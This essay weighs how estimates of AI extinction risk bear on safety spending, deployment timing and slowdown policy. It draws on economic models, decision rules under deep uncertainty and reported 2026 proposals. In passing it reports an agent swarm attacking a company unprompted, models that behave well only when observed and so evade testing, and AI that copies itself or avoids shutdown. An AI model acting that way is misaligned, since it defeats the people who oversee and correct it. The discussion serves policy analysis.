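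Suppose the US spent $85 per person on AI safety, which is 0.1% of output or about $29 billion. If this spending removed a hundredth of a 1% risk, lowering it to 0.99%, it would be worth $1,000 per person. Even if the risk were only 0.1%, removing a hundredth of it would be worth $100 per person, still more than the cost. But if the spending removed only a three-thousandth of the 1% risk, it would be worth about $33 per person, less than the $85 cost.

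Jones's model makes the effect of spending explicit. In the main case, there is a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Even unlimited spending could remove only half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that half. Future generations count for nothing. The draft of March 2025 gives these results:

| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of output each year | Risk that remains |
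|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

With a risk of 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

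These shares look too high, even on the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the model measures spending against ten years of output but the value of life against one year of consumption. Correcting this divides the benefit by ten. At a 1% risk, the first dollar then returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and 15.8% becomes the best share at a risk of 10%.

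In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most scenarios. That could still be true if safety work is more effective than his model assumes. In the model's main case, the first $85 per person removes only about a three-thousandth of the risk. In practice, researchers can try the cheapest and most promising ideas first, so their early work might achieve far more. A better estimate of what safety spending achieves would therefore be at least as useful as a better estimate of the risk.

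*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the risk is only about 1%. But that is the price of removing the whole risk, because the paper compares a risky AI with one that is certain to go well.

### Gambling on growth

Advanced AI might also make people much richer, so the decision involves more than how much to spend on safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return. In one model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first use it.

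The acceptable risk depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
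|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Someone who already has a comfortable home and plenty to eat gains little from becoming a hundred times richer, but would lose everything by dying. So even infinite consumption justifies only a slightly higher risk than 10% growth does.

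Longer lives change the answer much more. Jones supposes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life keep their value as people get richer, while extra purchases lose theirs. The choice also becomes one between two risks of death, so a person who is very cautious about money may still accept a one-in-four chance of extinction.

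In an even simpler model in the same paper, doubling the risk reverses the decision. A year of life in the US is worth about six times a year's consumption. Suppose each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. That risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should go ahead. At a risk of 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12% and they should never start. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth, so even at 1% they should eventually stop. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, by which time the total risk is 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the tradeoff.

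*The Economics of p(doom)* sets a much stricter limit than Jones's model. With γ at 1.5 and growth of 30% a year, it recommends developing transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Both assumptions should make people more willing to accept risk than in Jones's model, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the value placed on being alive compared with consuming more.

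The people who decide whether to take the risk may weigh it differently from the others who share it. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because the poor gain more from growth. In his slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than most people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

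Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### What a delay costs

Jones's models compare building AI with never building it. People could also wait while researchers make it safer, but about 170,000 people die of other causes every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies this choice for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who has to decide when to have a dangerous operation.

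In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

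Bostrom then lets safety work lower the risk over time. The table gives the best delay if all years of life count equally.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

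In this model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If the launch risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, which is too little to justify the delay. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by five points, so waiting is well worthwhile. At that rate of decline, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 99%.

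The 2.5% figure overstates the harm of waiting, at least at first. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Under the same rule, that rate would mean waiting until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so for a long delay the right level of risk lies between 6% and the level implied by the 2.5% figure.

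In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest during that pause, when researchers can study the actual system. The pause is useful only if developers are willing to act on what they learn. He also notes that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones, and that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into military projects.

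Some readers reject the conclusion. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI now abhorrent. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In a reply under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. His paper also cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on leaving out future generations.

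### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

For some decisions, it makes no difference whether the risk is 2% or 17%, because both are intolerable. Each decision in the table has a limit, the risk at which the answer changes.

| Decision | Limit | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 0.28% | Yes | No | No |
| Pay $5,000 per person to remove a tenth of the risk | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
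| Launch without delay if safety work halves the risk each year (Bostrom) | About 3.4% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build AI for 10% growth (Jones, γ = 2) | 4.9% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build AI for 10% growth and half the death rate (Jones, γ = 2) | 29% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Estimates of 2% and 17% lead to the same choice unless the threshold for the decision lies between them. Either estimate is high enough to justify the $5,000 safety measure and low enough to justify building AI that halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth. But if AI brings only faster growth and γ is 2, people should build it if the risk is 2% and refuse if it is 17%. In Bostrom's model, if safety work halves the risk every year, they should launch at once if the risk is 2% and wait a little over two years if it is 17%.

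The size of the risk also affects how much to spend on reducing it. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth is worth $20,000 per person, while cutting a 17% risk by a tenth is worth $170,000. People who disagree about the risk can still support the same inexpensive safety measures, but not necessarily the expensive ones.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Another common argument is that the exact probability hardly matters because extinction would also prevent every future life. Suppose 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. By this reasoning, that reduction would be better than a programme certain to save 10,000 people today.

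Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes it as preferring a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest amount. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) extends it to disasters, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some far more terrible outcome is even worse.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows why this is hard to accept. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, so he offers more. If the value of the reward has no upper limit, he can always name one large enough to outweigh your doubt, and handing over the wallet then has the higher expected value.

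*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* describes two ways to avoid this. One is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a trillion. The other is to cap how valuable any outcome can be, as Jones's model does when γ is 2 or more.

Both approaches have problems. With a cutoff, a tiny change in probability can turn a risk that matters enormously into one that doesn't matter at all. People could also ignore many small risks one at a time, even if together they were serious. With an upper limit, the value of helping people today may depend on how much good already exists, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down some very attractive trades. Suppose someone can repeatedly give up a thousandth of her chance of success to make the prize a million times as good. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after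 about 13,800 of them her chance is one in a million.

Even someone who accepts fanaticism can't conclude that AI should stop, because AI also has a tiny chance of protecting an immense future from some other danger. The same reasoning could rule out even a day's delay. Similarly, in Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. Enormous stakes magnify small probabilities on both sides, so people still need to know which probability is larger.

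Estimates of several per cent don't depend on any of this. A 1% chance that everyone dies means about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, and Jones's $100,000 estimate leaves out future generations.

Even very small risks can matter without counting future lives. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the whole US. If the chance of everyone dying were 0.00002%, the lowest figure from Carlsmith's reviewers, removing it would still be worth about $680 million to Americans alive today. At one in a trillion, it would be worth about $3,400, so only the value of future lives could justify a large effort.

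## What can be decided when no probability is agreed?

Calculating an expected value requires a probability, but two groups who argued about AI risk for eight weeks still ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. An individual can use the average of the two, but a government or a group of rival companies may find that nobody accepts it. Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. They have devised several rules for choosing in this situation, and different rules can lead to different choices.

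### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put a number on the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Many later theorists doubted that the distinction affects how people should act. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy a few plausible conditions acts as if she had a probability for every event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described choices that break those conditions but that many reasonable people don't want to give up.

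One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second also holds 100 balls, but nobody knows how many are red and how many are black. A player names a colour, draws a ball from an urn of her choice and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to name. A player who does so seems to think the second urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red and less than a 50% chance of giving black. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so no single probability fits both choices.

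A range of probabilities does fit her choices. Suppose she thinks the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, and values each bet using the probability in that range that is worst for that bet. Either bet on the second urn is then worth $30 to her, compared with $50 for a bet on the first.

This caution can cost her money. If she owns two tickets for the same draw from the second urn, one for red and one for black, she is certain to win $100. A dealer who offers to buy one ticket at a time could get both for $40 each and make a sure profit of $20. She avoids this loss only if she considers the two tickets together.

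### Three choices, two possible worlds

Suppose a government can let AI companies proceed at full speed, slow them down or stop them. The invented payoffs in this table show how much better or worse off people would be than if nobody built advanced AI.

| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +30 | −100 | 100 |
| Slow down | −20 | +20 | −20 | 20 |
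| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, proceeding has an expected value of 30 − 130p, slowing down has 20 − 40p, and stopping has zero. Proceeding is therefore best if p is below 11.1%, slowing down is best if p is between that and 50%, and stopping is best if p is above 50%.

Someone who refuses to use probabilities could choose the option with the best worst case, which is to stop. Because this rule compares only worst cases, they would still stop if safe AI were worth 30,000 instead of 30.

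*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) offers a milder version. A person may hold a set of probabilities, and she judges each option by its lowest expected value over that set. For a range from 0.12% to 20%, the lowest values come at 20%, where proceeding is worth 4, slowing down 12 and stopping 0, so she should slow down. But only the most pessimistic estimate affects her choice. If one more adviser says 60%, slowing down is worth −4 at worst and she should stop, even if a hundred others say 0.12%. People therefore have to argue about whose estimates belong in the range.

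Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same world. If AI is dangerous, proceeding yields −100 and stopping yields 0, so proceeding has a regret of 100. Slowing down has a regret of 20 if AI is dangerous and 10 if it is safe. Stopping has a regret of 30 if AI is safe. Slowing down has the smallest maximum regret, 20, so by this rule the government should slow down.

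This rule accounts for missed benefits, but it has an odd flaw, which is that adding an option nobody following it would choose can change which of the other options they should choose. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a crash programme that yields +200 if AI is safe and −500 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 500, so the government would reject it. But adding it raises the regret of every other option in the safe world, and the largest regrets become 170 for proceeding, 180 for slowing down and 200 for stopping. Under this rule, the government should now proceed.

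The size of the losses matters as much as the probability. If dangerous AI causes a loss of 1,000 when companies proceed and 200 when they slow down, proceeding is best only if the probability that AI is dangerous is below 1.2%, and stopping is best if it is above 9.1%. The largest regrets become 1,000 for proceeding, 200 for slowing down and 30 for stopping, so minimising the largest regret now means stopping.

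| Way of choosing | Losses of 100 and 20 | Losses of 1,000 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.12% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Expected value, p = 5% | Proceed | Slow down |
| Expected value, p = 20% | Slow down | Stop |
| Lowest expected value, p from 0.12% to 20% | Slow down | Stop |
| Smallest largest regret | Slow down | Stop |
| Best worst case | Stop | Stop |

Two ministers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can want different policies if one imagines a costly disaster and the other the end of humanity. Agreeing on a decision rule wouldn't help them until they agreed on how good or bad each outcome would be.

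### Precaution in both directions

People who favour precaution want governments to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it exists. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that inaction and regulation both carry risks, so a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it calls for. Stopping AI, for example, could delay medicines or leave the technology to more reckless developers.

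The table leaves out this problem because it gives stopping a payoff of zero in both worlds. Suppose that when one country stops, a careless rival builds dangerous AI instead, causing a loss of 150. Stopping then has a worse worst case than any other option, and slowing down is the most cautious choice. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people count the cost of the precautions and the new dangers those precautions create.

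Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which puts less weight on choosing a rule. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address them, and simulate it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. For example, in the table, slowing down fails if AI is dangerous, so an analyst might add a test and a promise to stop if the test finds danger.

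The method has worked for problems such as water supply, where engineers have good models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of whether or how AI would take over. If the model is bad, every simulation run on it can be wrong in the same way. Two plans may also fail in different futures, and people then have to decide which failure is worse.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why a choice that can't be undone should have to meet a higher standard than one that can. A developer who floods a valley to build a dam can't restore it if people later discover that they valued the valley more. Leaving the valley alone for now keeps both choices open, and option value is the benefit of being able to decide later using what people have learned.

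In the first table, a 10% chance of danger makes proceeding worth 17 and slowing down worth 16. Suppose waiting a year lowers the payoff by 2 but reveals for certain whether AI is dangerous. The government can then proceed if AI is safe and stop if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 − 2 = 25. If the test catches only half of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 20. If the government learns nothing, waiting is worth 15, which is less than proceeding immediately. With no false alarms, waiting is better than proceeding only if the test catches more than one in five dangerous systems.

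Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and after a disaster some industries may be unable to give it up. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people gain confidence that the technology is safe. They also found that if the damage a technology might do rises with its usefulness, one that promises faster growth should spread more slowly.

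Delay can do irreversible harm, just as publishing a model's files can. People can die waiting for a cure, and a country that gives up its lead may not get it back. If the loss from waiting a year is 12 instead of 2, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for.

How much people learn also depends on what they have to study. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended gradual release, because using weaker systems teaches people things that planning can't and reduces the chance that they will have only one try at getting a powerful system right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology with bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, so the same delay would now teach researchers far more. That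 is a better argument for slowing down now than fear alone, though it depends on researchers using the time well.

### Resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that do little good, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The main proposals rest on different assumptions about how that evidence will appear.

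Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better at absorbing harm of any kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, building expertise in government and helping defenders use AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because a single failure could then affect everyone. Most of these measures are useful even if AI never becomes very dangerous.

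Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach assumes that people will still be able to respond after the first serious failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure of a sufficiently capable system could leave no chance to respond. The openness that Narayanan and Kapoor favour is also hard to reverse, so resilience is less neutral between the two sides than it looks.

### Outside tests before release

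Tests can provide evidence before something goes wrong. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only after they have studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

Anthropic proposed a legal version in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that outside experts would test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that a government agency could block dangerous models. The rules would cover only developers who use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Critics have accused the company of using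 regulation to lock in its own position, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted. Small rivals would be exempt, which weakens that charge, but a start-up could still face the rules just as it began to compete.

Testing depends on evaluators being able to recognise danger, so a model that behaves well only when observed could pass. Testing before release also does not address harm during training or inside the company, which is one reason Amodei went further in September.

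### A coordinated slowdown

Amodei had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

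More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI. Their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The proposal has option value, because people who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary can still want it to be possible.

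On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require testing and limit the use of AI to build better AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The extra year or two he wanted in September is at least as long as that entire lead, so the US can't slow down for that long without losing it unless China also slows down or export controls hold it back.

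Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. The article also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but only Anthropic decides when it has done enough to resume. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

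OpenAI published its own plan a few hours later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise them as safeguards improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that they would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Diario TI notes that they didn't say what the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

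A limit on risk itself would seem more direct. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could hold companies to, say, less than a 1% existential risk per month. That limit would still allow a total risk of up to 11.4% over a year, and the assessors would need an agreed probability, which nobody has. A company could pass easily by choosing assessors who resemble the sceptics, while assessors from the concerned group might fail every company. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system but acknowledges that it would take more preparation and could be hard to run well.

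### The case against braking

President Trump rejected the September proposal within a day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he feared losing America's lead over China and thought winning the race would itself help deal with the risks. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hamper newer rivals. Sacks added that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

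Sacks has a point, since Anthropic has now delayed a model on its own and OpenAI paused work on its most capable systems in September. But OpenAI says it made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and a company that expects to be overtaken has less reason to hold back for long. A slowdown might also be good policy even though it might protect the leaders' profits.

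In the first table, this dispute is mostly about the −20 for slowing down, which is right only if slower development prevents most of the harm. Suppose Trump is right that a rival would pull ahead, so that the payoff from slowing down alone is −120 if AI is dangerous. Proceeding is then better than slowing down in both worlds, whatever the probability. Some people who are *more* worried than Amodei also doubt the −20. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If a slower path leads to the same disaster, with a payoff of −100, slowing down is again pointless, and the choice is between proceeding and stopping, with the threshold at 23%.

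The other disputed payoff is the value of slowing down if AI is safe. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that a slowdown would do companies little harm, because most haven't learned to use the AI they already have. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of US working hours in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes the head of an AI company who says most business customers don't use the newest models. If slowing down is worth 28 instead of 20 when AI is safe, it becomes the better choice once the probability of danger exceeds 2.4%, rather than 11.1%. These arguments are persuasive for office software but weaker for medicine, where a more capable model might find a treatment that existing ones can't.

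The administration's position has shifted somewhat since September. Amodei notes that it has agreed on an incident hotline with China, and that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A binding law would be harder to achieve. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto any bill they passed.

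### Measures that survive the disagreement

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter test than choosing the best minimum. One option is clearly better than another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the range. In the first table, with a range from 0.12% to 20%, proceeding and slowing down both pass this test against stopping, but neither passes it against the other. With the larger losses, the test doesn't rule out any option.

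Cheap safety measures can pass the same test. If we value a life at $10 million, a measure that removes a hundredth of the risk and costs less than $120 per person is worth buying whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.

Several proposals probably pass, because they also help against ordinary crime and accidents:

- Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, the US adopted a national policy on such screening in November 2026.
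- Better security for model files makes theft harder, whether the thief is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent.
- Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids limit the damage from cyberattacks, whoever or whatever launches them.
- Incident reports and outside evaluators produce the evidence that both sides say they lack.

Nobody has measured how much of the extreme risk these steps remove, so their everyday benefits are the safer reason to adopt them. If the concerned group is right, the steps would also leave most of the danger in place. For example, removing a hundredth of a 20% risk would still leave a 19.8% risk.

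Conditional agreements could go further, because people who disagree about the future also disagree about how often they would have to act on such agreements. Suppose companies promise to pause if METR finds that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. In 2023, the median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The sceptic would have expected to give up almost nothing by signing, while the concerned participant would have seen a good chance of a pause. Both could sign, provided they agreed beforehand what result would trigger the pause and how long it would last.
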